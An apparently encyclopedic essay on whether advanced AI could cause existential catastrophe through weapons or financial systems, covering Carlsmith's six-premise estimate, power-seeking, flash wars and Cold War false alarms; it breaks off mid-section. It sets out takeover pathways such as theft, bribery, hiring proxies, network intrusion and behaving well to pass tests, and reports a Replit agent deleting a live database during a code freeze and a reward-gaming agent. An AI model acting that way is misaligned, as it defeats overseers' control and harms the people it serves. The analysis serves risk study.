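# Whether Advanced AI Could Pose an Existential Risk Through Control of Weapons or Financial Systems

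## What counts as an existential risk, and how weapons and money are controlled

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Familiar examples include asteroids and nuclear war. Artificial intelligence is a more recent addition, although the worry is old. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might gain supremacy over the world, and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told the public to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. Much of the modern debate is about AI in general. A more specific question is whether an AI system could cause such a disaster by controlling weapons or money, whether people gave it that control or it took it.

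The answer depends partly on definitions, since researchers use both "existential" and "control" in several senses. It also depends on how armed forces and financial institutions work, and on where in their procedures software can act without a person's approval.

### Extinction and its neighbours

Extinction is the easiest outcome to define. Vold and Harris (2021) illustrate it in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* with the example of an asteroid as large as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

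Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive but takes away, for good, their power to decide their own future. For example, AI systems could run every army, power grid and bank and keep people fed and even comfortable, but no vote, strike or revolt could remove them.

In a civilisational collapse, governments, industry and trade fail across most of the world while many people survive. A large nuclear war followed by years of failed harvests could cause this. Whether the collapse is permanent depends on what the survivors manage to rebuild.

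A recoverable global catastrophe causes worldwide harm without destroying humanity's long-run prospects. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people, is an example.

Vold and Harris draw on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorts disasters by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly). Existential catastrophes are at the far end of both scales. They affect all or nearly all future generations, and either kill people or drastically and permanently reduce their quality of life. Accordingly, an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including a lasting loss of power over its own future. Some writers also count the collapse of civilisation in itself as existential. Vold and Harris found only one author who reserves the term for extinction.

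The choice of definition matters a good deal for weapons and money. Suppose an AI error starts a nuclear war that kills a billion people. If only extinction counts, the war would be an existential catastrophe only if everyone else died too, which experts consider unlikely, according to Vold and Harris. The explosions could not reach everyone, so extinction would have to come later, through uninhabitable land and a shortage of essential resources. If civilisational collapse also counts, the same war might well be existential. Under the definition based on humanity's potential, we could not classify the war until we knew whether humanity would recover.

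Suppose an AI system gathers so much wealth and influence that no government can act against it, but nobody dies. This is not an existential catastrophe if only extinction counts. Under the more common definition, it is one if the situation is permanent, because humanity has lost its power over its own future. The choice of definition matters especially for finance, because it is much harder to describe how a financial system could kill everyone than how it could help somebody dominate everyone.

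Researchers do not always study every outcome their definitions include. Vold and Harris focus on extinction because it is the least controversial case. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios of lost control over AI that were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four ended in extinction, one in large-scale war and one in economic disruption. Stix and colleagues left out disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain, so their count is a poor guide to how likely or important it is. The count also shows that few writers have worked out a war or a financial disaster in any detail.

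Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, however the term is defined. As Vold and Harris point out, arguments about the risk therefore have to be theoretical, and any probability attached to them is subjective.

### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and these goals can be mundane. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped produce, describes two ways such goals arise.

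In goal misspecification, developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but did not make the answers more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training examples. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

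Misalignment differs from an ordinary malfunction. A warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile may have the goal its designers intended and still be wrong. Stix and colleagues treat misalignment and "pure malfunctions" as separate triggers for a loss of control, and argue that malfunctions would happen occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers and officials roughly agree on this definition, but they disagree about whether the loss has to be lasting.

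The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, counted a case as loss of control only if AI systems operated outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this wording left unclear whether a case counts when people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, includes such cases by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.

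The European Union's Code of Practice sets a much lower bar. The code is a voluntary tool that helps AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to last.

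An incident from July 2025 falls between the two. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted data from his live database. Fortune (2025) quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases. Lemkin wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

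Lemkin could not reliably direct the agent during the episode, so the case fits the European code's wording. It does not fit either version of the international report's definition, because he easily regained control and got his data back. Stix and colleagues draw the same contrast using a similar case. But the European code deals only with systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and deleting one company's database falls far short of that.

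*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction. It could leave humanity marginalised indefinitely, which would still be existential on the common definition. A catastrophe could also occur without a lasting loss of control, and this case matters more for weapons. If an AI system's false warning led to a nuclear war, its operators might be able to regain control by switching it off a minute later, but the missiles would already be in flight.

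*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity can lose control of its own affairs if AI disrupts them enough, even when no AI gains that control.

### How a nuclear launch order comes about

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and, if it chooses, launch its weapons. It has to meet two competing demands. The weapons should always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise.

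The details differ between countries and governments keep many of them secret, but the outline of the American system is public. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars then track the missile and estimate where it will land. Officers at warning centres assess whether the data come from an attack, a test, a satellite launch or an equipment fault. If they judge the threat serious, senior commanders join a conference with the president, report what they know and advise on the options.

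In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president proves his or her identity with a code, and the military then sends an encrypted order to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers. Each crew checks that the order is genuine before carrying it out, and the procedures require more than one person to launch a weapon.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner. After detection and assessment, a president may have only minutes to decide how to respond. An AI system could be used at any stage of this process. Software that sorts radar signals cannot launch anything, but its output feeds into the assessment and then into the advice given to the one person who can order a launch.

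### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A ship's defensive gun qualifies when it is in automatic mode, because it detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. A loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it also qualifies. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses the target and fires, even from thousands of kilometres away. A cruise missile that steers itself to coordinates entered by a planner is not autonomous either, because a person chose the target.

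Both of those weapons are decades old, and neither needs modern AI. AI lets a machine recognise more kinds of targets and work in more kinds of places.

Armed forces can restrain such weapons by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out. A weaker arrangement lets the weapon proceed unless a supervisor intervenes. A supervisor has little time to intervene when a missile is seconds from impact, which is the main reason navies automated their defensive guns. States disagree about how much autonomy to allow.

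### The layers of finance

Control of the financial system is spread over several layers, each with its own institutions, and no single command is comparable to a weapons launch order. An AI system with great freedom to act in one layer may have none in another.

Trading is the most visible and most automated layer. Buyers and sellers send orders to an exchange, whose computers match them in fractions of a second. Exchanges run circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index stops the stock market for fifteen minutes.

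A matched trade is only a promise to exchange securities for money. In clearing, an institution called a central counterparty usually places itself between the two sides, becoming the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. It collects collateral from both, and if one side fails to pay, the other still gets what it is owed. The exchange itself is called settlement, and for American shares it normally happens one business day after the trade.

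Payment systems handle wages, rents and the very large transfers that banks make to each other. Banks settle those transfers through accounts they hold at the central bank. A failure of payment systems would hurt more people more quickly than a fall in share prices, since firms that cannot pay suppliers or staff soon stop operating.

Central banks support all these layers. They can lend to banks against collateral when nobody else will, creating the money in their own currency. Governments can also close markets, guarantee deposits and freeze accounts. These backstops depend on working computers and on officials who can see what is going wrong.

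### Three routes to control

People can grant control, as when an investment fund gives an AI agent an account and authority to trade, or a navy switches a gun to automatic. The Singapore Consensus includes "passively ceding control" among its loss-of-control scenarios and adds that people might lose control by deliberately releasing highly independent AI systems.

An AI system can also seize control, which means obtaining it without authorisation. It might use stolen passwords to enter a payment system, or exploit a software flaw to reach a military network. Seizing control of a nuclear arsenal would be much harder than reading its files, because the system would have to produce an order that the launch crews accepted as genuine.

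The remaining route is indirect, with people keeping formal authority while an AI system shapes what they see or do. An officer who assesses a missile warning from an AI summary still makes the judgement, but bases it on material the system selected. A mistake in the summary, or the officer's habit of trusting it, would be enough to distort that judgement without any deception. Deliberate influence is also possible. The European code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists harmful manipulation as a risk separate from loss of control, and names "high-stakes decision-makers" among its possible targets. A human in the loop offers less protection on this route than on the others, because the influence works through that person.

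The routes can overlap. Stix and colleagues warn that a very capable future system could manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access or wider permissions. The users would have formally granted it control, but without understanding what they had approved.

Bengio and colleagues trace the wider expert disagreement about loss of control to different expectations of what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. This disagreement leads to three positions on AI control of weapons and financial systems. The first is that a misaligned AI could use these systems to take power from humanity and keep it. The second is that handing them over is dangerous even if no AI ever seeks power, because errors, rapid chain reactions or a gradual surrender of human judgement could do the damage. The third is that neither danger is an existential risk,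 because people would keep or regain the most important controls and the world would recover from any harm.

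## The case that a misaligned AI could use weapons and money to take power

Money and weapons are useful for many different goals. According to this argument, an AI system with a goal nobody intended could work this out, and a capable enough system could acquire so much of both that people could no longer stop it.

An AI system would not have to hate people to take power from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect AI systems to have "weird, strange, alien preferences", as they write in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (quoted by the website Prometheus Root). They argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In a conflict, "an artificial superintelligence would crush us", according to the book's description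 at the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

Others who hold this position are much less certain. One of them, Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into steps so that readers could dispute each one separately.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. They are the "strategic systems" in the table. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true and covers the period up to 2070.

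| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
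| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 per cent. Because the result is a product of probabilities, changing one of them can change it substantially. If the others stay the same, doubling the probability of the fifth premise from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the result to 10.3 per cent, while raising the first premise, that strategic systems will arrive, to 100 per cent gives 7.9 per cent.

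Weapons and money matter most for the fifth premise, which is about whether people contain or lose to AI systems that have already done about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

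Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent far too low. Carlsmith had also written a shorter version of the argument with three premises, to which Soares assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. They disagreed most about the third premise, that misaligned systems would disempower humanity once deployed. Carlsmith put its probability at 20 per cent and Soares at 95.

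Soares also objected to the method. Somebody who feels unsure and answers 50 per cent every time will reach 12.5 per cent after three premises but only 1.6 per cent after six, so the answer depends partly on how many premises the argument is divided into. People also struggle to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards must have failed, which is a reason to expect less of the remaining ones.

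Carlsmith had listed these problems in his report and added that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. But he replied that some outcomes require several separate things to go wrong, and that combining them into one or two premises can hide this. The criticism is a good reason to distrust the 5 per cent estimate, but it doesn't provide a better one, and Soares's 77 per cent also comes from multiplying probabilities.

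### Why power would be useful to a system with the wrong goal

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to power-seeking. In 2012 Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He concluded that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Commonly listed aims include staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

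Carlsmith uses the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its goal leads it to supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town suffer, but the rest of the world is safe. The danger grows if the system breaks into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resists engineers' attempts to take it off the grid.

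AI agents have learned to seize resources in a simple game of hide and seek. OpenAI trained them in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps and rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take the blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because whoever controlled these objects tended to win. Carlsmith cautions against reading too much into the result, since the environment was very simple and nobody was trying to discourage the agents from grabbing things.

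Other dangerous technology does not resist correction in this way. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not act to prevent the cleanup.

### What money could buy

According to Carlsmith, a misaligned system could get money by stealing, investing, selling products and services, or gaining influence over rich people. It would then have to turn the money into other things.

Computing power is the most obvious purchase, since it lets a system run faster, train new systems or run more copies of itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies could run. He imagines the first AI system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used to train the system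 could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each.

A workforce of 300 million copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned as much as well-paid programmers or traders, their income would pay for more computers to run more copies. The estimate depends heavily on training a model taking far more computing power than running it. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million copies, still a very large workforce.

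A misaligned AI could also use money to hire people. A system without a body needs people or robots to move and build things, and Soares points out that one can hire people for physical tasks without meeting them. Some of these workers would not know who employed them, and Carlsmith suggests that others would knowingly do illegal work for enough money.

An AI system with money could bribe officials to overlook something or insiders to grant it access. Much of the political influence that money can buy is legal. Carlsmith mentions lobbying, influence over regulators, and support for chosen politicians or companies.

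Legal ownership would then protect what the system had gathered. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent the servers and buy the property, so the AI systems' base officially belongs to people. From outside, it might look like an investment firm that uses a lot of computers, so the authorities would have little reason to enter.

A large theft can stay hidden for a while. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours cites the theft of $624 million from the cryptocurrency network Ronin, which went unnoticed for six days. But that sum is less than the cost of one modern chip factory, which Carlsmith puts in the billions. Money is also useful only if other people honour it, and banks and governments can freeze an account once they know who is behind it. A bank balance would therefore be most useful to a misaligned system while its plans were secret, and nearly useless in an open conflict.

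### What weapons could add

The most obvious way for a misaligned AI to use weapons is to coerce people who refuse bribes. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might threaten political leaders, or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs, to make them cooperate.

Weapons could also deter people from shutting an AI system down. Karnofsky compares this to many small countries, which others hesitate to attack because of the damage they could do in return. Carlsmith imagines a conflict so destructive that people would rather share power with the system than keep fighting. He doubts this arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power.

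Humans might struggle to deter a misaligned AI. Under mutually assured destruction, each side knows where to strike back, but an AI system with copies in many countries might have no clear location to target. It might also survive biological weapons that would kill its opponents.

Finally, weapons could destroy rivals, including human armed forces and other AI systems. 80,000 Hours argues that if humans were extinct, they could never threaten the system's power again. But Carlsmith notes that the world's infrastructure is built mainly for human use, so a system that killed everyone too early might soon have no electricity or spare parts.

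People who hold this position disagree about how much existing weapons matter. Soares worries about an AI that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon with technology it had invented, and has little interest in one that makes money on the stock market. Carlsmith replied that stories of a takeover through economic output, persuasion or captured conventional weapons are harder to tell than stories with new biological weapons or tiny self-copying machines, particularly if the AI cannot hack at will.

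On Soares's view, keeping AI out of today's missile systems and trading floors would do little to prevent a takeover. But Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system could control automated weapons and factories much more easily than ones that need human labour, so on his view it matters a good deal how much people automate.

### Why formal permission might not matter

Karnofsky expects people to grant AI systems much of this access without being tricked, because it will be profitable. Companies would use AI throughout the economy, perhaps including to operate robots and military drones. Carlsmith makes a similar point with a thought experiment about extremely intelligent chimpanzees. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or give an army an advantage, somebody would use them despite the risk, and competitors would feel pressure to follow.

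If people denied a capable system access, it might break in. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no connection to the internet. A system might also trick or persuade someone who had access, or it might avoid guarded equipment by renting ordinary servers under a false identity.

Karnofsky argues that even if governments allowed human-level AI to use only a tiny share of the world's computers, a system that escaped would find plenty of spare computing power and few competitors for it.

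The argument is persuasive for money and servers, because businesses trade with strangers and rent servers to them every day. It is weaker for armed forces. The Stuxnet worm broke machines, but commanding a machine for months while its owners try to take it back is much harder. A nuclear arsenal would be even harder to command because every launch order goes through checks. A misaligned system would more plausibly exploit weapons that people had already connected to AI, or make its own.

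### Why it might wait

A failed takeover would expose the system and probably end with its shutdown. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith therefore assumes that an AI would try to take over only if it saw a realistic chance of success. Until then, good behaviour would serve its goal better. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people hold off attacking the government until they see a chance to act together and win.

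80,000 Hours retells a story from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. After years of accidents with self-driving cars and military drones, AI systems have become more capable and more reliable. Researchers build one that can improve itself, test it in isolation and find nothing wrong, so they connect it to the internet. The economy grows and everyone is pleased. Then the system kills everyone in the world with a weapon it has secretly made. It had behaved well so that it would be released and then kept switched on.

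If this is right, a system with good goals and a patient system with bad ones would both pass safety tests, so passing is weak evidence that a system's goals are good. The theory is also hard to refute, because good behaviour fits it as well as bad behaviour does. Carlsmith offers a way to test it, however, because he expects weaker systems to deceive people clumsily before stronger ones do it well. The behaviour of AI agents in simulated wars and on real networks is therefore relevant evidence.

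### Would a misaligned system seek that much power?

People don't always do whatever it takes to get something useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for existential catastrophe therefore has to show that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would help them.

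The argument requires more than slight misalignment. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has the wrong goal but threatens no one's future. Thorstad adds that researchers' examples of goals going wrong fall far short of the misalignment required, and that many involve very simple systems. In one, an agent that lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see put a bucket over its head. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove that most goals favour keeping one's options open, but Thorstad argues that their theorem does not support the claim of severe misalignment either.

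Carlsmith answers that people's restraint depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Power might be nearly that easy for a very capable system to get, and the system might not share the values that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats the incentive to seek power as a separate condition, which depends on how easy a takeover would be and how well people could control the system.

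Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand morality too well to make crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave sensible reasons. But Carlsmith distinguishes understanding what people want from being motivated by it, and a patient misaligned system would have given Thorstad the same answer.

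Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power does not by itself establish that AI systems would seek it in the dangerous way. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and accepts that training might produce systems that never consider taking power. He also says this step is one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead.

### Can intelligence defeat organised opponents?

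Soares thinks the main obstacle to gaining a decisive advantage is very likely a lack of high-quality thinking. On this view, a system that understood biology and engineering well enough could design the technology it needed and pay people over the internet to help make it.

One reader of the 80,000 Hours article replied that no plan in history has worked so perfectly. The reader argued that even a brilliant planner would make mistakes, because nobody has data on conquering all of humanity at once. In a conventional war, the reader added, an AI would need electricity while people could live without it, and nearly all military equipment still has some manual parts.

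Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. He notes that some research takes laboratories, experiments and time, however clever the researcher. A system's strength also matters only relative to that of its opponents, who would have better defences than today and AI systems of their own. People often compare humanity's future under advanced AI to the position of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith is cautious about this comparison because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to mice.

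Karnofsky replies that even AIs with ordinary human skills would threaten civilisation if hundreds of millions of them worked together against it. He compares them to an equally large population of skilled people on another planet who could attack us through the internet.

Extinction is an even harder outcome to reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many different places and conditions, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The legal and security outlet Lawfare considers it an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and judges that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle it.

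Soares's version of the argument is the most frightening, but it is very hard to check because it depends on inventions that nobody has made. The versions that use money, hired workers and existing weapons are easier to picture because these things are familiar, but that also means people know more about how to resist them.

### Would many AIs act together?

The same reader thought that a slow takeover would give other AIs time to appear. If the theory is right about how natural power-seeking is, they should see one another as rivals. They might fight among themselves, or one might attack humanity prematurely to prevent more competitors from appearing.

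Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate. "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," he writes. Copies of one system could cooperate easily because they would share a goal and might exchange information better than any human organisation. Carlsmith adds that humanity could lose its power without any single AI ruling the world, much as chimpanzees have lost out to humans even though no single person or government rules the world today.

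But in his essay, Karnofsky assumes, without showing, that the AIs would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks what would follow. Cooperation between copies of one model seems quite plausible. It is much less clear why systems from different companies, with different goals, should trust each other more than they trust their human owners, who already supply them with electricity and hardware.

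### Would people notice in time?

Carlsmith expects warning signs because weaker systems should be worse at judging what they can get away with. People would catch some of them lying, breaking out of test environments or taking resources without authorisation. Some incidents could be serious enough to lead to new laws, product recalls or international bans. High-profile accidents similarly helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

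Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on warning signs. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and punishing a system for lying may teach it to lie only when it won't be caught. More capable systems would be caught less often, so there could be fewer warnings as the danger grew. Some companies and governments might also carry on despite the warnings. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions are still a problem.

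Soares is more pessimistic. According to a summary of his comments for the Alignment Newsletter, he thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could cause trillions of dollars of damage but could not destroy humanity, so the world may never get such a warning. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but points out that people can move quickly from peace to civil war once they think they can win.

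The risk therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, people will have time to learn from failures that money or force can still repair. Carlsmith's estimates leave room for this, since he gave humanity a 60 per cent chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment even after a trillion dollars of damage.

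## The case that handing over control is dangerous without a power-seeking AI

Even AI systems that never sought power could help cause an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such dangers systemic. They arise from interactions among many AI systems, companies and governments, and can do so even if no single system behaves badly.

Making AI systems pursue the goals their owners intend would not remove these dangers. Two armies could have perfectly obedient weapons and still end up in a war that neither wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, including a misaligned takeover and a gradual transfer of power to well-behaved systems. These scenarios rest on such different assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

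### Why rivals would hand over control

Speed is the simplest reason to hand over control. If one navy's defences react within a second and its rival waits half a minute for an officer's approval, the rival may lose its ships before the officer decides. Companies face similar pressure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that insist on close human supervision to lose business to firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers. They also expect countries that rely on people for defence to fall behind countries that give AI more power.

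Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country scores higher by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, but both score higher if neither races than if both do. The decision to let AI control weapons can have the same structure.

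They reject this picture of the AI race, partly because racing is dangerous for the winner too. Suppose the risk of an accident takes 1.5 points off the value of automating weapons. Automating alone is then worth 2.5 points, less than the 3 for joint restraint, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to automate first. But a country that expects its rival to automate gets half a point for automating too and nothing for holding back. Restraint would then depend on whether each country could see what the other was doing.

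Competitors also want their systems to work. No general wants a weapon that attacks friendly troops, and no bank wants software that loses its money. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI, point out that every military technology meets organisational and cultural resistance. A few spectacular failures could put commanders off the more ambitious uses of AI, such as complex drone swarms. Governments and campaigners have also limited some weapons, including blinding lasers, more than most people would have predicted. People can often take back what they have delegated, too, though how reassuring this is depends on what they have handed over.

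### War at machine speed

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warned of a "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In such a war, automated forces on both sides would react to each other faster than people could intervene. The name recalls the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices.

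Imagine that two rival navies patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. One boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel. The other side's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack and jams the boat's radio. The first navy has programmed its boats to treat jamming as a sign of an attack, so they open fire. The other side's boats fire back and call in missiles from the shore. Every machine has followed its instructions, and the admirals don't learn of the battle until several minutes after it starts.

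Circuit breakers can halt trading on a stock exchange because every order passes through the exchange's computers. In war, no third party stands between the two sides in this way, so, as Scharre points out, there is no referee who can call a time-out.

Better testing would only partly reduce the danger, because two systems could be reliable in their owners' tests and still be dangerous when they met. Each navy could run its boats through thousands of simulated encounters, but it would have to guess how the rival's software behaves, since the rival keeps it secret and may change it just before a crisis. An enemy would also look for ways to confuse the boats.

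The admirals could still recall their boats, and leaders may find it easier to stop if nobody has died. When Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that it might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. But he had hours to decide. In a flash war, leaders would not have those hours before the first exchanges, though they might still have them before deciding whether to fight a bigger war.

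Only a much bigger war could be existential. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least a million people across several regions, and they doubt that autonomous weapons alone could soon cause one. They cite an estimate that $100 drones could cause 100,000 casualties for $40 million, assuming half the drones failed and delivery doubled the price. At that rate, a million casualties would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

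Their doubts were partly about production, and they cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine, where both sides use huge numbers of small armed drones, has made that forecast out of date. Their other argument, that states already have more destructive weapons, holds up better. They note that the American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries. A clash between machines would therefore be most dangerous if it put nuclear forces on alert and made someone more likely to believe a false alarm.

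### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

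On 3 June 1980, the displays again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the displays against the sensors, which had detected no missiles. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent computer chip.

During one of these alarms, though historians are unsure which, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to the memoirs of former CIA director Robert Gates, the aide first reported 220 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

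On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when Soviet computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of rockets.

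In each case people compared the warning with other evidence, such as a different sensor or their knowledge of how a war would probably begin. This check mattered especially in 1979, because the designers of the exercise had wanted the attack to look realistic. A machine that responded only to those screens would have had no information that weighed against firing. The officers also had a few minutes to check, which they would not have in a flash war.

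But these cases cannot prove that people are reliable, because if someone had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. People also recognized the false alarms partly by checking faulty machines against working ones, and an automated system could make the same comparison if its designers had thought of it. Petrov could not launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Much of what we know about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

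Human judgement can also be worse than a machine's. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them. The false alarms support the narrower conclusion that a check is valuable if it uses separate evidence and has time to work. An officer who sees only an AI system's summary and has two minutes to decide lacks both the separate evidence and the time.

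### When nuclear weapons can no longer hide

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back. A country has nothing to gain from a surprise attack if enough of its rival's weapons would survive to destroy it. Nuclear powers therefore put some missiles in submarines, which hide in the ocean, and others on lorries, which can keep moving.

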